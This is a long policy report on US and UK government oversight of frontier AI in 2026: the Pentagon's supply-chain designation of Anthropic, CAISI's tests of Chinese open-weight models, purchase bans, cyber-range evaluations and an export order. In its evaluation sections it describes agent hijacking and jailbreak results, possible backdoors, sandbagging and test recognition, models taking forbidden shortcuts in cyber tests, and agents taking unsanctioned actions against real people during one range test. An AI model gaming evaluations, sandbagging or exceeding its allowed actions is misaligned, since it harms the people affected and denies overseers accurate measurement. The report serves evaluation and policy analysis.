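The rulings concern different statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, but the D.C. Circuit majority read FASCSA as not requiring one, and the court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive. Under the two rulings, civilian agencies can use Claude, but the Pentagon can exclude it from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work.

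The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed its actions to a failed negotiation. Neither court binds the other, so both findings can stand even though they are hard to reconcile. Lin was also judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which are much harder to explain as a dispute over one contract term.

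On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, gives this one better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

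### What the Pentagon knew about Claude

The department had little evidence of Claude misbehaving. Its main example was from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The other incident was a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use. The episode revealed nothing about how the model behaves, though it might reasonably have worried a military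 customer.

Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government abandoned this claim in court. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and it cannot see the department's prompts. To change the model, it has to train a new one, which the department can decline to install.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with answers from people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. Yet the department did not discuss them or explain why they were inadequate when it made its case for the designation.

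The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. This is a real concern because a tester can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But the concern applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than others in this respect.

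The designation was therefore not a way of scrutinising a model. Hegseth's ultimatum required Anthropic to remove two limits on use, and compliance would have given the department no information about Claude. The government could have tested Amodei's claim that the model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but Lin mentions no such test when describing the department's reasons.

### Dependable supply and usage limits

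The Pentagon has a serious case for wanting fewer restrictions. Commanders need to know before an operation that a system will work, and a contract dispute during one could get people killed. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Katsas worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" if Anthropic trained its restrictions into the model. The case is also democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses military power but have no such control over a company's executives.

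The problem also extends to contractors. If a weapons maker builds Claude into a product, the Pentagon inherits Anthropic's terms without negotiating them. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Michael made this point on CNBC on November 20 and said Anthropic forbids weapons development. But RedState's account of the appeals ruling lists weapons development among the uses the company allowed.

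Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. It had tested Claude and believed the model could make fatal mistakes in autonomous warfare or gather more information on Americans than its user intended. A manufacturer that knows of such weaknesses has good reason to refuse the uses they affect. The company also argued that a use can be lawful simply because the law is out of date. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and it did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere.

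The Pentagon could choose another supplier under either argument. It is harder to say whether it needed a designation to keep Claude out of its contractors' products. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with excluded companies, and the department never explained why those rules were not enough.

### The cost to Anthropic, contractors and the Pentagon

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the announcements. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It says it has already lost billions in business because of the blacklisting, according to CNA's *Anthropic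 seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Anthropic has nonetheless prospered. The D.C. Circuit noted a reported valuation above $900 billion, and the company went public in November at a far higher valuation. It could afford to litigate in two courts and keep its limits. A smaller supplier that depended on defence work might have had to give in.

Contractors have to find out where they use Claude, including inside other companies' software. Those whose contracts contain the FASCSA clauses may have to report that use and stop it. Trade associations told Lin that members had lost contracts and frozen partnerships before her injunction. Some contractors may now drop Claude to avoid deciding which uses the exclusion covers.

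The Pentagon has given up a product that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities", though not all at once. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. News reports in April said the NSA, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that the ruling would discourage other developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. But OpenAI, another large supplier, still says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military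 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon can accept limits similar to Anthropic's in some form, and its dispute with Anthropic may have been more about who has the final say.

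## Chinese open-weight models: government tests after release and purchase bans

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because it controls Claude. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control, so voluntary review is harder to apply to open-weight models.

Officials can test a published model without permission, but they can no longer delay its release or get copies that have already been downloaded fixed. Washington's main response to Chinese models has been to stop the government itself from buying or using them.

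### How CAISI tests a model without its developer

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the usual method. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. They reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. They did not use the online service of Z.ai, the Beijing company that made the model, and CAISI warned that the service might give different results, especially on security.

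The method gives testers a fixed copy of the model that the developer cannot change or monitor, but they can't learn from it what the company does with the data people type into its app.

| Chinese model | Results published | Main American comparisons | CAISI's overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every test |
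| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | A modest improvement on V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Leading American models on cyber tasks | Well behind them, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

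CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched the model but before it published the weights. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### How far behind the models are

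The first evaluation covered 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI (2025) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. But Kimi K2 Thinking came top on one of the two maths tests.

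The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on a well-known maths test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language. Private tests are harder to game because developers can't train on the questions, but outsiders can't check them. However, CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

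To combine the scores, CAISI uses a method from exam marking called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the model's chance of success at σ(θ − δ). The function σ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the model's ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and other weights would produce a different gap.

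The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while an independent index showed it holding steady, and suggested that CAISI had a political agenda. UK AISI estimated that leading Chinese open models trail by four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four on cyber tasks, which fits that range.

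The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that officials should look at what Chinese models can do as well as how far they trail the frontier. Capability is a better guide to danger, because a model behind the frontier can still help an attacker. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

### Security, safeguards and censorship

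CAISI's early tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

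Not all Chinese models share these weaknesses. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, though it was more vulnerable than American models to tailored attacks. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, it never refused any of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

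In the safeguard tests, CAISI left on the extra filters that American developers run alongside their models and added none to the Chinese models. This comparison is fair for a company that plans to run a downloaded model without filters, but less fair as a judgement of Z.ai's service. The results also understate the potential for misuse, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

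On censorship, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two tests, so the results aren't directly comparable. The language gap suggests that censorship matters more for a Chinese-language news service than for an American company using the model to write code.

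Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first evaluation as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". Such language makes the results easier to dismiss as propaganda, but CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In 2025 it found that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

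There is no public sign that a Chinese developer has changed a model because of these tests. GLM-5.2 is more robust than DeepSeek's earlier models, but it comes from a different company, and CAISI does not claim that its tests caused the difference.

### From device bans to a removal order

The first bans came before CAISI published any of this. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states followed, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks.

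Congress then added restrictions to the annual defence act of December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The ban also covers contractors, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), and the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research. Another section requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

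On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. It acted under FASCSA, the supply chain law that the Pentagon had used against Anthropic. Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days, and DHS will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issued parallel orders without publishing reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

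Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's online service. The company stores data on servers in China, where the government can demand it, and it collects personal information when people create accounts. Researchers had also found serious flaws in its iPhone app. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. Italy's privacy regulator had acted against the same service.

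An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own servers sends no data to DeepSeek, so these reasons don't apply to it. DHS still included other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The justification for covering them is DHS's briefer warning that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. CAISI's hijacking results would have supported a narrower version of that warning, for agents that handle sensitive data, but the press and law-firm accounts of the order don't mention those results.

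### What a purchase ban controls

The DHS order covers the government's own systems and part of its supply chain. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied DeepSeek products or used them in government work. They have three business days to report anything they find, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). DHS published the order in October, almost three months after it took effect, so contractors learned of this duty late.

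The order has probably changed little inside the agencies. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported in 2025 that the Agriculture Department had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, which its filters blocked. Some Pentagon employees had used the service before their department blocked it. In practice, the order mainly replaces separate agency decisions with one rule that also covers contractors. DeepSeek does not appear to have challenged the order in court.

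The DHS order names only DeepSeek and does not restrict private companies or individuals outside government work. A contractor could replace a DeepSeek model with one from Moonshot or Alibaba and still comply, though Section 1532 might still prohibit the replacement on a Pentagon contract.

Modified copies are harder to control. A company can download a model, retrain it on its own data and sell the result under a new name. An agency that buys the product may not know where the model came from, and the seller may not know either if it bought the model from someone else. A purchase ban also can't stop criminals from using the weights. The foreword to the House report described below cites press accounts that an attacker breached South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 using a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

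### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation. They requested documents and briefings from three American companies and found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and the coding company Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

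The chairmen found that companies ranging from start-ups to the Fortune 500 widely use Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure covers only one service and leaves out companies that run the weights on their own machines, so total usage is unknown.

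The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would address renamed copies if sellers knew which models their products contained. These are proposals, and private companies remain free to use the models.

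The inquiry may have influenced Cursor. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the competing Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

### Security, cost and the charge of protectionism

The security argument for purchase bans rests on the limits of testing. Senator Tom Cotton warned that Chinese models might contain backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He is right about auditing. Anyone can run as many tests as they like on open weights, but the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reliably show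 how a model will behave in rare conditions.

Uren found the chairmen's account of the risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files it downloads. These precautions are sensible with any supplier, but they work better for a customer-service chatbot than for an agent with access to a power company's controls. The proposal to keep the models out of sensitive infrastructure is therefore easier to defend than a ban covering every federal contract.

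Chinese models attract businesses mainly because they cost less. The chairmen found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the small chunk of text developers charge for) as Chinese ones. That gap often overstates the saving, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. When CAISI measured the cost of finished tasks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. Companies also value the freedom to modify a model, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

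China's foreign ministry responded to the DHS order by objecting to the "over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The charge of protectionism has some merit, because the chairmen worry about market share as well as security and want a national programme to build American open-weight models. They cite Huawei as a precedent, since its cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a legitimate concern, but less so for a model that a company has already downloaded, since nobody in Beijing can switch off the copy. The company would still need Chinese developers for the next version, and the chairmen note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

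## Testing models on simulated networks: cyber benchmarks in Britain and the United States

Officials and companies need to know how far they can trust a cyber benchmark like the one used on Kimi K3 before they act on its scores. Britain has published far more than the United States about the methods and results of its recent tests.

### How a cyber range works

UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began by asking chatbots questions about security, which shows what a model knows but not whether it can use that knowledge. It then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a prepared system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. The institute has 96 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the hardest typically require at least ten years'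 experience.

An intruder in a real network needs to use many of these skills in the right order. A model could be good at each one and still fail to use a password it found earlier or spend hours on a dead end, so a cyber range tests the whole attack. UK AISI's best-documented range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its builders planted weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. They estimate a human expert would need about 20 hours.

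The model starts with access to the network, as if an attacker had already got in. It runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next, with no human help. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. In the version that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model is told whether it has completed the whole task but not whether it has made partial progress. Testers usually run each model ten separate times.

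The testers count the steps completed in each run and take the average, which separates models that would all score zero if only a full takeover counted. But the steps come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck at one provides no evidence about the later ones. On Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack the industrial ones.

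The runs are cheap, at about $85 for one that used the full budget with Claude Opus 4.6. Building a range takes much more effort, and UK AISI's newest took five months.

### UK AISI's results from April to December 2026

The April figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the May figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

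| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs (average of 22 steps) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
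| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. A newer version with the same name did better in May, so a government that tests a model only once may miss a substantial gain.

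The two older ranges had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI intended Zero Energy to be much harder. It built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated software that protects individual machines.

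The model had to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator account, and nobody had planted a route to it. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to take control. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this.

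Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run. Both models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

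Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The machines lacked the latest security updates. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation, which may have mattered because the test's goal was a password hash.

A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. The institute called this a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

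Because of the error, the result is poor evidence that the models could break in from outside. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, so the error alone probably doesn't explain the two successes. Real attackers often get inside by other means, such as a deceptive email, so it is useful to know what a model can do from there. The next version of Zero Energy will test both starting positions.

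### Chance and a pass-or-fail threshold

Ten runs are few enough for luck to affect the result. If a model has a probability p of completing a range in any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, the chance of no success is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, in ten runs and 0.9³⁰, or 4%, in 30 runs.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | Chance of no success in 30 runs |
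|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 3% | Almost zero |

If a rule labelled a model dangerous for completing the range at least once in ten runs, a model with a 10% success rate would avoid the label about a third of the time. Two teams could therefore test the same model correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack once in ten attempts, so a second set of ten runs might easily have shown no success.

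A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Even a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten runs in about one test out of 20. To rule out a success rate of 10% with 95% confidence, testers need 29 failures in a row, and to rule out 1% they need 299. At $85 a run, 29 runs would cost about $2,500 and 299 would cost about $25,000. A government can afford that, though reading the records of 299 long runs would take a lot of staff time.

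Low success rates matter because attackers can try repeatedly. Someone who made 299 attempts with a 1% chance each time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker's odds would be worse on a real network, because early failures might alert the defenders.

Success rates are also uncertain. Three successes in ten runs is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so some of Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones may have been luck. Its first successes on Cooling Tower are further evidence of a real gain. The Zero Energy result is less uncertain, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would complete all 12 runs only about 3% of the time.

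A better rule would state the number of runs and the confidence required. For example, officials could label a model unless it fails 29 runs in a row. A model with a 10% success rate would then avoid the label only 5% of the time, but one with a success rate of just 2% would get it 44% of the time. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the label leads to. Testers also need more ranges, because more runs on the same network don't show how the model would do on a different one.

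### The classified American benchmark

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 uses similar tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set the threshold. The NSA director designates models in consultation with the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

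The label determines which models fall under the order's voluntary access framework, but it does not block a release. The White House also told Homeland Security to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The label could therefore give defenders access to a model as well as warn officials about it.

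Little is known about how the NSA has used the threshold. The order does not require the director to announce a designation, so a model could receive the label without the public or rival developers finding out. Some agencies had access to such models before the order. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI could use Mythos Preview but CISA could not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

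Keeping a test secret has the advantage that developers can't train on it, either to raise a model's score or to make the model fail and avoid the label. Attackers might also learn something from a detailed test if it were published.

In July 2026, NIST unveiled a separate platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

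However, secrecy also hides mistakes, as the Federation of American Scientists objected. Outsiders can discount part of the Zero Energy result because UK AISI disclosed the faulty router. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, a developer might have no way to find it or to contest the score. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the criteria don't go through the public comment process usual for federal standards. It adds that submitting models to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in a foreign developer's home country.

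The NSA could keep the tasks secret and still publish the token budget, the number of runs and the scoring rule. Outsiders could then judge how often the threshold is likely to mislabel a model, while developers would gain little help in training a model for the test.

### What can make a score misleading

#### Tests become too easy

No model could complete expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. UK AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

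The institute can no longer measure the strongest models well this way. It had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Fixed thresholds also go out of date as models improve. A rule based on completing The Last Ones would have applied to no model in March 2026 and to two by May. Officials would have to keep raising the threshold or accept that it would soon cover most leading models.

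#### Results depend on the budget and tools

McFadyen and colleagues gave models much larger token budgets than usual and tracked how their scores rose. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. In the capture-the-flag tests, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. They conclude that evaluators should report scores across a range of budgets.

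A token limit can change a test's result. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished. Better tools or a human guide could raise scores further. A threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the token limit and tools, and a low score may only mean that the testers stopped the runs too soon.

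#### Models may behave differently in a test

A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting it. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures. This suggests that hiding a test from a capable model is difficult, though it doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour.

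Scores can also be too high. Models took forbidden shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in one set of the institute's cyber tests, according to The Decoder. AISI says this is why its staff review the records of runs by hand before publishing results.

The tests can create risks. In July 2026 UK AISI gave agents internet access during a range test, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute found no resulting harm but could not be certain when the main agent understood that its actions were real. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

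#### A simulated network has weaker defences than many real ones

Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to investigate a warning or disconnect a machine. A good security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The range was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. But it lacked the neglected old systems that make many real networks easier to attack.

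Tests on real software and hardware give a more mixed picture. Irregular, a private evaluator, ran such tests in September 2026. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". The NCSC also warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

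### Which consequences have followed from a government score

A company can use its own risk ratings to attach consequences to a score. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said its preliminary tests of Astra could not rule this out, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk.

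UK AISI published its Zero Energy result more than three months later. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports the institute's statement that the result supports OpenAI's rating. Independent confirmation is useful because a company has commercial reasons to understate a danger or exaggerate its model's power, but by then OpenAI had already begun to act on its own findings.

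Companies have also restricted access voluntarily. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some of them pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's scores for the two models were also close, but neither company had to restrict anything because of them.

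OpenAI later created access tiers for people who defend networks, and those in the upper tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. In testing, this model responded to 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

GSA's contract clause could make a government's score more consequential, but no agency has publicly used the clause to test or suspend a product. The closest American example of a government test with consequences may be the testing that reportedly took place before the June export order on two Claude models was lifted.

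In Britain, the visible consequences have mainly affected organisations that might be attacked. In an open letter in April 2026, the UK government cited UK AISI's work as an independent assessment of what models can do and told business leaders to plan for rapid progress. Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services and linked to the institute's Mythos Preview results. Black's letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, said Ofcom would check the operators' progress and consider whether they needed to do more.

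After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix software flaws within hours. It expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, when defenders can no longer rely on a developer's safeguards. This advice may prevent damage, and giving it required no power over OpenAI. There is little public evidence that a British range result has led a developer to change or delay a model.

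The American threshold could gain legal force indirectly. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that the voluntary framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects from a responsible company. A developer that skipped the government's test might then find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit over an attack carried out with its model, even though the order does not require it to take part.

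## The export order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a binding order that required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

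### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strictest safeguards it had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

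The US government, UK AISI and several private testers spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

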